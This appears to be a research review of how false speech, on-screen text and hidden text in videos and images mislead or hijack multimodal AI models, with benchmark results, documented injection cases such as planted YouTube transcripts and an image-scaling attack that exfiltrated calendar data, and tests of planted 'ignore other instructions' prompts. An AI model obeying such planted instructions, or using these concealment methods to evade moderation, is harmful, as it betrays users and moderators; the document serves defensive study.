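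- WorldSense has multiple-choice questions that draw on both sound and picture. The researchers used 1,585 of them.

For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and had a synthetic voice state it. They mixed the voice into the soundtrack at twice its normal volume, repeating it for the whole clip, and left the frames unchanged. For the four models below, they also tried the same wrong answer as on-screen text, and on MMA-Bench they combined the speech and the text.

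The attack success rate is the share of answers that matched the chosen wrong answer. The next table gives it for MMA-Bench, in per cent.

| Model | Picture questions: speech | Text | Both | Sound questions: speech | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.3 | 50.3 | 83.1 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
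| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

False speech can change a model's answers about the picture. It lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on picture questions from 76.7 to 63.8 per cent, although the frames were unchanged.

Speech and text that give the same false answer mislead this model far more often than either does alone. If the two worked independently, their combined success rate on picture questions would be 1 − (1 − 0.243)(1 − 0.503), or about 62 per cent. The measured rate was 83 per cent, so the agreement itself seems to have made the model more likely to give the false answer. The Gemini models show little sign of this effect on picture questions.

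Chen and Ghadiyaram also put one wrong answer in the speech and a different one in the text. On questions about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the text's answer 57.6 per cent of the time and the speech's answer 20.5 per cent. The disagreement hardly helped the model find the right answer, since it still gave one of the two wrong answers 78 per cent of the time.

PandaGPT, an older model, was almost unaffected by false speech in most tests. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition. That weakness would also keep a model from using accurate speech.

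### Why does Gemini do so much worse on WorldSense?

The Gemini models that resisted false statements on MMA-Bench often followed them on WorldSense. The first column below shows how often answers matched the chosen wrong option by chance, before the researchers added anything.

| Model | Nothing added | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
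| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

One likely reason is that the added words made different kinds of claims. On MMA-Bench the voice named an object, while on WorldSense it stated an answer to the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be able to check whether a clip shows a horse, yet treat a stated answer as helpful information. This would also fit its small losses on two parts of VisualTextTrap, where the text falsely described the scene.

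A test of different kinds of speech on WorldSense supports this explanation for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attack succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time with random speech, 33.5 per cent when a voice gave only the letter of a wrong option, and 35.6 per cent when it read out the whole option. The letter contains no information about the video, so the model must have been responding to the claim about the answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reading out the whole option was far more effective than giving the letter alone, with success rates of 64.0 and 23.2 per cent.

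However, the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97 per cent of the MMA-Bench picture questions correctly without added speech, but only 67 per cent of the WorldSense questions, and a model may rely more on hints when it is unsure. Using both kinds of statement on the same questions would separate the two explanations. (A statement of the answer is still not an order, which raises the separate problem of obedience.)

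These are also the most recent video results. On WorldSense, false text misled Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest of the four models, more often than it misled either Gemini 3.1 model. No comparable video test of current OpenAI or Anthropic models seems to exist.

### How long and how loud?

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested the effect of text that is on screen for only part of a clip, using a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MMA-Bench questions about the picture. The model got 18 per cent of answers wrong when the text was present for a quarter of the clip, and 23 per cent when it was present for half. They don't give this model's error rate on the same questions without text, so some or most of these errors may have had other causes. A brief caption in a long video would also be on screen for much less than a quarter of the video.

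The false speech was obvious at the volume used in the main experiments. Sixteen people watched videos with and without an added voice, and reported whether they noticed one and how many of its words they understood. The researchers measured the success rate separately, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and other videos from WorldSense.

| Volume of added speech | Ratings that reported an added voice | Ratings in which the person understood every word | Attack success rate |
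|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Speech that most listeners missed still changed a few answers. At the lowest volume in the table, the increase is 3.6 points, or about 50 of 1,385 questions. The listening figures are rough because there were only about 22 ratings at each volume. The listeners had also been asked about an added voice, so ordinary viewers might notice it less often.

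A false label can also affect moderation, where an uploader can easily guess what the model will be asked. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested this on MetaHarm, a collection of YouTube videos that includes harmful ones. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified only 26.2 per cent of the harmful videos before any speech was added, and 20.4 per cent when a voice repeated a few words meaning "safe". A longer message that also told the model what to answer reduced detection to 8.0 per cent. That message also made the model less likely to call harmless videos harmful, so it shifted answers towards "safe" in general instead of concealing particular scenes.

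### Why do models follow the text?

Experiments have traced part of the effect to the image encoder, at least in CLIP. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites earlier work linking the problem to the way CLIP's encoder mixes written and visual concepts. CLIP gives related vectors to a picture of a dog and the written word "dog". This helps it match pictures with captions, but it also makes a false label count as evidence of what the picture shows.

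*Dyslexify* (2025) went further by locating the parts of CLIP that make it sensitive to text and suppressing them. *Not What You Asked For* describes these parts as attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. In the encoder's later layers, they move information from the tokens that contain text into the single vector that represents the whole image. The researchers tested this cause by intervening on the heads, not just observing them.

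The encoder still captures the picture, though. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) gave CLIP a picture of a stingray with "tape player" written on it. CLIP could tell the stingray from the text when the possible descriptions mentioned both an object and the words written on it. LLaVA also relied less on the text when its prompt was more informative. The vectors therefore contained enough information for the right answer, and the outcome depended on the wording of the descriptions or prompt.

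The effect of false speech also can't come from an image encoder, because speech never passes through it. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured how much false speech raised the score of the attacker's option, compared with the other wrong options, at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's language model. The difference was close to zero in the early layers and became positive in the late ones.

By layer 25 of 28, the speech had pushed the model towards the attacker's option in 105 of 113 questions. It had pushed the model the wrong way in 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the speech, so a correct answer doesn't mean that the model ignored the false statement. However, the method reads every layer as if it were the last, so it could miss an effect in earlier layers that is stored in a different form.

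The evidence on attention, the weight a model gives to each token as it writes its answer, is weaker. When text appeared for part of a clip, that part received 43.9 per cent of the attention in wrong answers to picture questions and 34.3 per cent in correct ones. This is only a correlation, and another experiment counts against a simple causal link. The same false speech received 50.6 per cent of the attention near the end of a clip and 42.8 per cent near the beginning, but accuracy was 23 per cent in both cases.

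Other explanations remain proposals:

- Language models learn from text before they learn from pictures. *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (2025) argues that they therefore rely too much on words and too little on visual tokens. This fits typed prompts and transcripts better than overlay text, which reaches the model as visual tokens. It would explain overlay text only if the tokens for pictured words have much the same effect as typed words.
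- Models that process sound learn to transcribe speech, and Chen and Ghadiyaram suggest that this training strengthens the influence of spoken words. PandaGPT's results are consistent with this, but it differs from the other models in many ways.
- On-screen text is usually true. Qi and colleagues note that the text in existing video benchmarks mostly agrees with the picture, so a model can score well by trusting it. If training videos are similar, training would reward the same habit.
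- A model may fall back on text when it is unsure what the picture shows. Qi and colleagues favour this explanation, but their results are mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B was right far more often without text on LLaVA-Video than on Video-MME, 87 per cent of the time compared with 48, yet it gave the false text's answer more often on LLaVA-Video, 71 per cent compared with 62. The videos and questions differ, so this doesn't rule out uncertainty as one cause among several.

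### A remedy that separates text from scene

Qi and colleagues built a system called VTHM-MoE on top of Qwen3-VL-8B. It tries to detect a contradiction between text and scene before the model answers:

1. Two encoders process the same frames, one specialised in reading text and the other meant to capture the scene.
2. The system picks the 32 most relevant pieces of the video for the question. For each piece, it passes on the scene vector, the text vector and the difference between them.
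3. Halfway through the language model, it compares the two vectors and calculates their similarity, c, which ranges from −1 to 1.
4. It sends each token to one of four small networks, called experts, trained on contradictions about time, actions, objects or space. The chosen expert's output then adjusts the token.

The rule for choosing an expert is:

routing score = G + ((1 − c)/2) · T

G is a learned preference for each expert, and T is the system's estimate of which kind of contradiction the video contains. When text and scene match perfectly, c is 1 and T has no influence. When c is 0, T has half its full weight. A token from a video without false text still passes through an expert, but G alone determines which one.

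Qi and colleagues trained the new parts on more than 7,000 samples from LLaVA-Video and left the original model unchanged. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B before and after the remedy. The accuracies without text and with text that agrees with the picture are calculated from the paper's metrics.

| Source | Contradicting text | No text | Agreeing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 27.8 → 77.1 | 87.3 → 72.5 | 99 → 79 |
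| Video-MME | 28.4 → 42.6 | 47.7 → 46.7 | 94 → 57 |
| TemporalBench | 12.1 → 52.7 | 61.9 → 53.1 | 94 → 57 |

The remedy greatly improves accuracy with false text, especially on LLaVA-Video, the source of its training samples. But it also removes much of the benefit of true text, and it lowers accuracy without text by 15 points on LLaVA-Video and 9 on TemporalBench. Qi and colleagues write, based on the 389 groups that have all three versions, that the remedy preserves accuracy without text and improves it with true text, but their main table doesn't support this. If false text, true text and no text were equally common, average accuracy would rise by about 5 points on LLaVA-Video but fall by 8 on Video-MME and 2 on TemporalBench.

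The TemporalBench result may be even less impressive than it looks. The paper describes questions with four options, but for seven of the nine systems tested on this part, the percentages of correct answers and of answers matching the text add up to 100, give or take rounding, as they would if the questions had only two options. If so, a system that guessed at random would be hard to mislead with text and would score 50 per cent, but it wouldn't be useful. The remedy's scores of 53, 53 and 57 would be only slightly better than that.

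Chen and Ghadiyaram tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 998 short clips with false speech added. The attack success rate on WorldSense fell from 60.6 to 52.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same clips without false speech lowered it to 58.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the false speech. On 107 questions, the model trained without false speech gave the attacker's answer and the model trained with it did not, but 48 of the latter's answers were still wrong. Telling the original model to distrust spoken or written directions about how to answer lowered the rate only to 58.8 per cent.

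### True captions help

Models that follow false text also benefit from true text. On Video-MME, text that stated the correct answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 47.7 to about 94 per cent. That is an extreme case, but ordinary captions also supply facts that a picture may not show, such as a speaker's name or the location of a scene. Some questions are about the text itself, such as the benchmark's example about which logo is on the wall of a bowling alley. A model that ignored all text would have to guess.

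Whether a model would do better to ignore captions depends on how many of them are false. If q is the share of false captions, following the text and ignoring it give the same accuracy when:

q = (accuracy with true text − accuracy without text) / (accuracy with true text − accuracy with false text)

On Video-MME, Qwen3-VL-8B would gain from ignoring captions only if more than 71 per cent of them were false. The threshold is 39 per cent on TemporalBench and 17 per cent on LLaVA-Video, where the model does well from the picture alone.

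A moderator cannot assume, as the calculation does, either that all errors are equally serious or that captions are false at random. Most captions on a platform may be accurate, but an uploader with something to hide has a reason to add a false one to the video that the moderator needs to catch. For moderation, the model should read the text and report its content, but base its judgement on the picture.

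## Can text reach the model without the viewer noticing it?

Yes, and the easiest way is to use text that never appears on the screen. Some applications give the model a caption file or video description that most viewers never open, and people have publicly demonstrated planting text there. Almost all the evidence for text hidden in the picture itself comes from still images.

"Hidden" can mean four different things:

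| Kind of hidden text | What the viewer sees | What the model receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a channel the player doesn't show | nothing, unless they open it | typed words | public cases on YouTube |
| Too brief to read | a flash, or nothing | all the words, if the sampler picks that frame | no direct test on video |
| Too faint or small to notice | slight unevenness, or nothing | pixels that may still be legible | still images |
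| Legible only after resizing | a different picture or a texture | the text, in the smaller version | still images |

### How captions and transcripts enter the prompt

Whether the words come from a caption track or from speech recognition, the application pastes them into the prompt alongside the user's question.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) describes one such pipeline, which gives the model eight frames from each video. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the soundtrack, and the pipeline copies the passages spoken within four seconds of each frame into the prompt as time-stamped lines. It also adds as many as 400 characters from the transcript as a whole, and it can add any text it reads in the eight frames. The prompt includes a heading with the instruction to treat all of this as context and not as established fact.

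Lin ran this pipeline on 900 questions about long videos. Speech transcripts added 1,344 characters per question on average, and text from the frames added 274. The software had no speech to add for 35 questions and no text from the frames for 118.

A pipeline like this can miss a planted sentence because its eight windows of eight seconds cover only about one minute in total. In a 44-minute video, a sentence spoken at a random moment has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of entering the prompt with its neighbouring frame. The same exposure rule applies to inserted scenes. If an application passes on the whole transcript, a sentence anywhere in it reaches the model.

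### Does the added text change the answers?

Lin placed the same transcript text at four points in the prompt to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same evenly spaced frames each time.

| Position of the transcript | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No transcript | 46.2% |
| Before the question | 50.7% |
| Between the question and the answer options | 47.2% |
| Between the options and the instruction on how to answer | 48.1% |
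| After everything else | 47.8% |

Only the text placed before the question produced a statistically reliable gain, of 4.4 points, while text at the end of the prompt produced a gain of 1.6 points. An older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, showed the same pattern, with gains of 7.2 and 1.8 points. The result still needs a planned test, because Lin decided to vary the position only after seeing other results, and the newer model's difference between the two positions would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

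Text read from the frames made almost no difference. In a version of the pipeline that chose frames partly by relevance, accuracy was 47.4 per cent without this text and 47.2 per cent with it.

These transcripts were meant to record the speech accurately, so they don't show how much a planted sentence would change what a model says. They suggest that its effect would depend partly on how the developer arranges the prompt, which an uploader normally can't see.

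### Words that nobody said

Transcripts made answers clearly worse when the question was about violence or crime. Lin asked a yes-or-no question about each of 400 clips, 200 from each of two collections. Half of the clips showed violence or other dangerous or criminal events.

| Collection | No transcript | Transcript before the question | Transcript at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence, fights and ordinary scenes | 91.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |
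| UCF-Crime, surveillance footage | 85.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

On XD-Violence, the entire drop in accuracy came from the violent clips. The model recognised 83 of 100 fights without a transcript and 62 with one at the end of the prompt. Lin attributes this to the model taking the speech as evidence of an ordinary scene.

The surveillance footage had no speech. Whisper tends to invent words from silence, and 160 of the 200 transcripts contained "thank you for watching" at least three times. With these transcripts, the model answered "no" for 55 of the 100 clips that showed an incident, up from 28 without them. Nobody planted these words, but they worked much like hidden text because a person watching the clip would never come across them. Lin did not filter out invented transcripts. Doing so, for example by first checking whether a clip contains speech, might prevent many of the additional wrong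 answers.

Developers can also be wrong about whether the model receives any text. An earlier version of Lin's study credited transcripts with improving accuracy on both collections, but the software had no transcripts for those clips, so it added no text and gave no warning. The software now reports how many questions received text.

### Documented cases of planted text

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos. *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, shows that when ChatGPT accessed the transcript, it output a message that the injection had succeeded and started making jokes as a genie. Rehberger tried the same thing with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but Bard couldn't load the transcript and either described other videos or made things up.

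ChatGPT got the text through a plugin called VoxScript. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, whose writer also tried the trick, the plugin read video descriptions as well as transcripts. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, called the trick the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild. Viewers would have had no reason to suspect anything unless they opened the transcript, where they could have read the instructions.

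In early 2025, a YouTuber called f4mi went further and hid text even from viewers who switch captions on. She wanted to stop people using AI to copy her videos. According to PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos*, she filled her caption file with reworded passages from public-domain books, formatted to be invisible in the player. AI tools that relied on the file, including ChatGPT, then invented claims about the video. Hackaday points out that a program that downloads such a file can't distinguish the real subtitles from the filler.

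Her method didn't work on tools that transcribed the soundtrack themselves. The extra text also crashed some phones, so she kept it only in the UK captions. AI summarisers then read the clean Australian captions instead. She planted only filler, but someone could presumably plant instructions the same way.

Neither case comes with a success rate, and both involve products that have since changed. The cases show that this route has worked on real videos, but only tests of current products would show how often it still works.

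Transcribing the soundtrack protects an application from text hidden in a caption file, but the transcript can still contain words invented during transcription, as with the silent surveillance clips, or speech that an uploader mixed in at low volume.

### Text shown too briefly to read

Text can appear too briefly for a viewer to read and still reach the model, which receives each sampled frame as a still picture with every word in it. An editor can't be sure the model will receive the text, though, because the sampler may skip that frame.

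The table below is a rough calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that people read about four words per second, an ordinary speed for silent reading, and that the text appears at a random moment. The chances come from the exposure rule.

| Time on screen | Words a viewer could read | Chance of sampling at 1 frame per second | Chance with 32 frames from a ten-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at 30 per second | 0 | 3% | 0.2% |
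| 0.25 seconds | 1 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 2 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1 second | 4 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 seconds | 8 | 100% | 10% |

Suppose a ten-word sentence appears for half a second. A viewer would have time to read about two words, while a model that samples one frame per second would have an even chance of receiving all ten. If the model sampled only 32 frames from a ten-minute video, it would almost always miss the sentence. An editor who knows which moments the software will sample could avoid these odds by placing the sentence at one of them.

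Many viewers without time to read a sentence would still notice something flash past, and could pause the video to check. The reading speed is an average for continuous text, and people can recognise a short, familiar word faster.

No study seems to have shown the same flashed text to both people and models. *TempJail* (2026) examined how the timing of subtitles affects attempts to make models produce forbidden content. It used five-second videos and gave the models every frame, so its results don't cover text that the sampler might skip. The largest Qwen3-VL model succeeded with a single inserted frame, which suggests that one frame could be enough for text to reach a model, but a user who doesn't know about the text wouldn't ask about it.

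Re-encoding could remove the shortest flashes of text. If a platform converts a video from 60 to 30 frames per second by dropping every other frame, text that appears in only one frame has an even chance of disappearing, but text shown for half a second would survive.

### Text too faint or small to notice

The main evidence on faint text comes from *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025), which tested a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model chose each animal's breed from four options and got 91 per cent right. Zhu then added a faint written instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The added text could change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by no more than a fixed limit.

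| Largest change to a pixel value | As a share of the full range | Planted answer given, text written once | Best result with the text repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3% | 26.6% | 37.6% |
| 16 | 6% | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| 32 | 13% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

Without the text, the model would have picked that wrong answer about 3 per cent of the time, if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The success rates are slightly inflated because Zhu tried five font sizes and reported the best result for each setting.

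Zhu didn't test whether people notice the text, but describes it as very hard to notice in one example at the lowest limit. That seems plausible for a 3 per cent change. A change of 13 per cent, the setting at which the text worked best, is closer to a faint watermark, and many people would probably spot it on a plain background.

Model size also mattered. In a preliminary test, Zhu put clearly visible text on a photograph of a tiger. Every model could read it, including one with 3 billion parameters. But the open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer didn't follow even a simple instruction in the text, while LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a harder instruction to respond as if the tiger were a different animal. The test used a single photograph, and the models are now old. Size may matter less when the text makes a false claim instead of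 giving an instruction, since the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B usually gave the answer stated in a false caption.

Zhu tested neither video nor compression, so what follows is inference. Video compression saves space partly by discarding faint, fine detail, so it would remove some of this text. Some could remain, since some of the faint pixel changes aimed at frame selectors kept part of their effect after re-encoding. Text that stays in one place for many seconds should survive better than moving text, because the compressed file can reuse the same detail from frame to frame. However, still letters over a moving scene are easier for people to notice.

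Very small text is probably a poor way to reach a model through video, because resizing and token compression often leave less detail than there was in Zhu's 672 × 672 pixel photographs.

### Two texts in the same place

People can also read text that models miss. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each contained two overlaid texts, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried to transcribe the texts. The table gives the share of texts transcribed exactly, with the range across the models and two prompts.

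| Image size and text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 512×512 pixels, sharp outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512×512 pixels, soft shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64×64 pixels, sharp outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64×64 pixels, soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, the models read the outlines and almost never the shading, even when the prompt said there were two texts and explained how to separate them. The Gemini models usually gave two texts with that prompt, but the second was nearly always wrong. Asking a model to look for hidden text may therefore lead it to report text that isn't there.

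Shrinking the image removed the thin outlines and left the shading, which the models then read almost perfectly. Resizing an image can therefore change which text a model reports. People read the shading at both sizes, but they had unlimited time and were told to write down all the text they could read, so someone watching a video might well notice only the outlines.

Soft shading consists of broad shapes, which compression usually preserves better than fine lines, so I expect it to survive re-encoding in a video, perhaps better than the outlines would. However, İncidelen and colleagues tested only still images. Movement in the scene behind the letters might make the shading harder for both people and models to read.

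### Text that appears after resizing

When software shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel from nearby pixels in the original, and some methods use only a few of them. Suppose the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each four-by-four block. The small picture then depends on only one sixteenth of the original pixels. The other pixels make up most of what a viewer sees at full size, but they have no effect on the small picture. If the pixels that remain form a different pattern, that pattern appears only in the small picture. Methods that average all the pixels in a block make it much harder to hide a pattern this way.

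*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that the effect worked on real products. These included Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and another company's AI service, Genspark. When Gemini's command-line tool was set to act without asking for confirmation, a picture that looked harmless led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so the user couldn't see the version the model received. The post gives no success rates, and the researchers first had to work out how each product resized images.

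Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report success rates of 87 and 91 per cent in *Chameleon*, but they tested one model on 20 images, and their abstract gives a different figure, 84.5 per cent.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of a different effect. They blended the shapes of letters into busy textures such as woven cloth and leaves. Shrinking the picture smooths away the fine texture and leaves the larger letter shapes, as squinting does. They counted a success only if a model reported the text in the smaller version but not at 512×512 pixels. They averaged the results over 300 images and four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

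| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64×64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128×128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224×224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336×336 pixels | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the text is invisible to people at full size. The images with two texts give good reason to doubt that it is, because people read almost all the softly shaded text that the models missed. Text can therefore pass this test of concealment and still be obvious to a viewer.

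None of these resizing studies used video, but the two effects would probably not carry over to it equally well. A pattern that depends on exact pixels is fragile because video compression changes pixel values, and a platform that makes its own smaller copies gives the model's software different pixels to start from. The pattern would be more likely to work if a user gave the model the original file, though even that file has normally been compressed once.

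The larger shapes should survive compression. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues with 100 images, the success rate was 69 per cent with JPEG compression followed by further smoothing, and 68 per cent without it. JPEG works on single pictures, so this test doesn't cover the compression that video formats apply between frames. In a moving scene, the texture would also have to keep disguising the letters from one frame to the next.

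The bigger obstacle is that video systems rarely shrink frames to 64 pixels. Even for a very long video, Qwen3-VL has about 110 visual tokens left per frame, which correspond to a widescreen picture of roughly 448×252 pixels. In the tests on still images, the effect had nearly vanished at 224×224. Systems that fit many frames into one large picture come closer to the vulnerable sizes, so they would be the first to test.

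## When does a model obey instructions placed in a video?

A model may read an instruction planted in a video without obeying it. When researchers inserted a clip of text instructions into short videos, small open models followed them in roughly 15 to 28 per cent of cases. In another test, the rate ranged from below 1 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to 100 per cent for Kimi-VL, an open model.

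### Why can a model mistake content for a command?

Chat models learn from examples where the request is in the user's turn, and an uploaded video normally goes into that same turn. In *Erase the Injected Region*, for example, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a video together with an instruction to answer a question about it. Special tokens may show where the video begins and ends, but they don't indicate that someone other than the user wrote the words inside it.

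AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or an email account, have the same weakness. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes how they take in untrusted web pages and the user's instructions through the same context, with no clear boundary between them. According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, and later researchers showed that images and sound could also carry the injected instructions.

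Models seem to distinguish internally between following the user's instruction and following a planted one. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. In most layers, the classifiers identified which instruction the model was following with close to 100 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers recorded the activations after adding one answer or the other, so the classifiers may partly have detected what each answer said.

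A second experiment is more convincing. When Lu and colleagues shifted the model's middle-layer activations in one direction, it followed the user more often, and shifting them in the opposite direction made it follow the planted instruction more often. Obedience therefore seems to depend more on how the model selects between the two instructions than on whether it can tell them apart.

### Is "add salt now" an instruction to the model?

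A false caption changes what a model says about a scene, but in tests by Qi and colleagues, the misled models still tried to answer the user's question. A planted instruction, by contrast, gives the model a different task.

Grammar doesn't separate the two. Suppose a cooking video shows the caption "add salt now", which is an order meant for the cook. The right response depends on what the user asked for:

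- If the user wants a summary, the model should report that the recipe calls for salt at this point.
- If the user asks what to do next, "add salt" is the correct answer, and repeating the caption isn't obedience.
- If the user tells a kitchen robot to follow the recipe, the robot should add the salt, because its user told it to do what the video shows.

A useful test is whether the user's request, read sensibly, covers the action. A request to follow the recipe covers adding salt, but not buying a particular brand of pan or sending an email. The test is harder to apply when the text or speech in the video is about the model's answer. A voice over a harmful video might falsely claim that the video is "safe" or instruct the moderator's model to give that verdict, and both are meant to produce the same wrong answer.

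Some planted instructions change only how the model carries out the user's task. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the user asked what the characters in a video were doing, and the planted instruction was to answer in Portuguese. The model answered correctly, in Portuguese, that they were flying. A user would notice the change of language at once but might miss an advertisement added to a correct answer.

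### A benchmark that scores both tasks

Lu and colleagues published a benchmark in December 2025 that covers video, images and audio. Each test combines an ordinary user question with a harmless planted instruction. For video, they put the instruction in a three-second clip of black text on a white screen, which they inserted at the start, middle or end. The instruction was for the model to ignore its other instructions and print a specific string of ten random letters. For images, they attached a block of text to one side of the picture, and for audio they inserted a synthetic voice.

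A model would practically never print the right string by chance, so the string makes obedience easy to measure. The benchmark has three scores:

- Completion is the share of altered files for which the response contains the whole string.
- The following rate also counts partial attempts, meaning at least eight of the ten letters in a row.
- User accuracy is the share of files for which the response contains the correct answer to the user's question.

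Hong and colleagues reran the benchmark in October 2026 on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 1,000 questions for each medium. These are the results without any defence, in per cent.

| Model and medium | Planted task completed | User accuracy, unaltered file | User accuracy, altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, video | 26.9 | 38.0 | 20.2 |
| 3B, images | 4.6 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| 3B, audio | 8.5 | 60.6 | 25.9 |
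| 7B, video | 16.3 | 38.3 | 27.4 |
| 7B, images | 8.3 | 59.3 | 46.6 |
| 7B, audio | 8.0 | 66.6 | 32.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly half its accuracy on video. Accuracy on unaltered videos was already low, perhaps partly because the scoring counts correct synonyms of the reference answer as wrong.

Other results don't support this table's apparent ranking of video as the most dangerous medium. In the original tests by Lu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B completed the planted task about as often for images (25.1 per cent) as for video (28.2 per cent). The video text also filled the screen, while the image text sat beside the picture.

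The ranking changed again when Hong and colleagues replaced the random string with 75 varied instructions, such as changing the language of the answer or adding unrelated content. The 3B model completed 36.8 per cent of the planted tasks in audio, 13.2 per cent in video and 6.3 per cent in images. The 7B model completed 52.5, 16.2 and 16.9 per cent respectively. The original test may have understated the risk from audio because the model had to pick out ten letters from a synthetic voice, which is harder than switching to another language. The results of the two tests are not strictly comparable, because the varied test also used five-second video clips and had another language model judge the responses.

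### Warnings can make obedience more common

Both studies tested warning the model as a precaution. A general warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, told it to watch for injection attacks that try to trick it into harmful, unauthorised actions. Both studies also tested a more specific warning to ignore any instructions in the material. The table gives the completion rate on video, in per cent.

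| Model | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9 | 34.8 | 27.1 | Hong and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.3 | 29.9 | 35.6 | Hong and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.2 | 26.9 | 32.9 | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.4 | 11.5 | 24.0 | Lu and colleagues |

Each test used 1,000 videos, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but most of these differences are larger. The general warning clearly backfired on both Qwen2.5-Omni models. It also lowered their accuracy on the user's question, from 20.2 to 15.1 per cent for the 3B model and from 27.4 to 21.8 for the 7B. The general warning made little difference or helped slightly on the two models that Lu and colleagues tested. The specific warning raised completion on three of the four models and did not help the fourth.

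The effect of the general warning also varied with the medium. It barely affected Qwen2-VL-7B on video, but on images it cut the same model's completion rate from 25.1 to 10.7 per cent. On Kimi-Audio, a speech model, it raised the completion rate from 12.6 to 27.9 per cent, and user accuracy fell from 45.6 to 7.5 per cent.

Lu and colleagues suspect that a warning draws the model's attention to the planted instruction, making the model more likely to follow it. This would explain why the specific warning, which refers directly to instructions in the material, did worse on most of the models. The general warning mentions harmful actions, and printing ten letters harms nobody, so a model might reasonably treat the warning as irrelevant. That could explain why a warning fails to help, but not why it makes the model follow the instruction more often.

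The warnings may also have backfired because any unfamiliar system prompt disturbs models this small. Neither study compared the warnings with an irrelevant prompt of the same length, which would have tested this. Both used only one wording of each warning, so a different wording, or the same one on a larger model, might not backfire. But a developer who adds a warning without testing it on video may be making the system less safe.

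### When the model completes neither task

A planted instruction can make a model's answer wrong without making the model do what the attacker wanted. On audio, the 3B model's user accuracy fell by 34.7 points, although it fully or partly followed the planted instruction in only 18.4 per cent of cases. At least 16.3 points of the drop therefore came from cases where the model did not follow the instruction at all.

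Many of these failures may be unsuccessful attempts to obey. If a model mishears the letters and prints the wrong string, it fails to answer the user's question, but the benchmark doesn't count it as following the instruction. The varied instructions, which required no spelling, support this explanation. The 3B model at least partly followed 41.9 per cent of them, more than enough to account for the 32.4 points of accuracy it lost.

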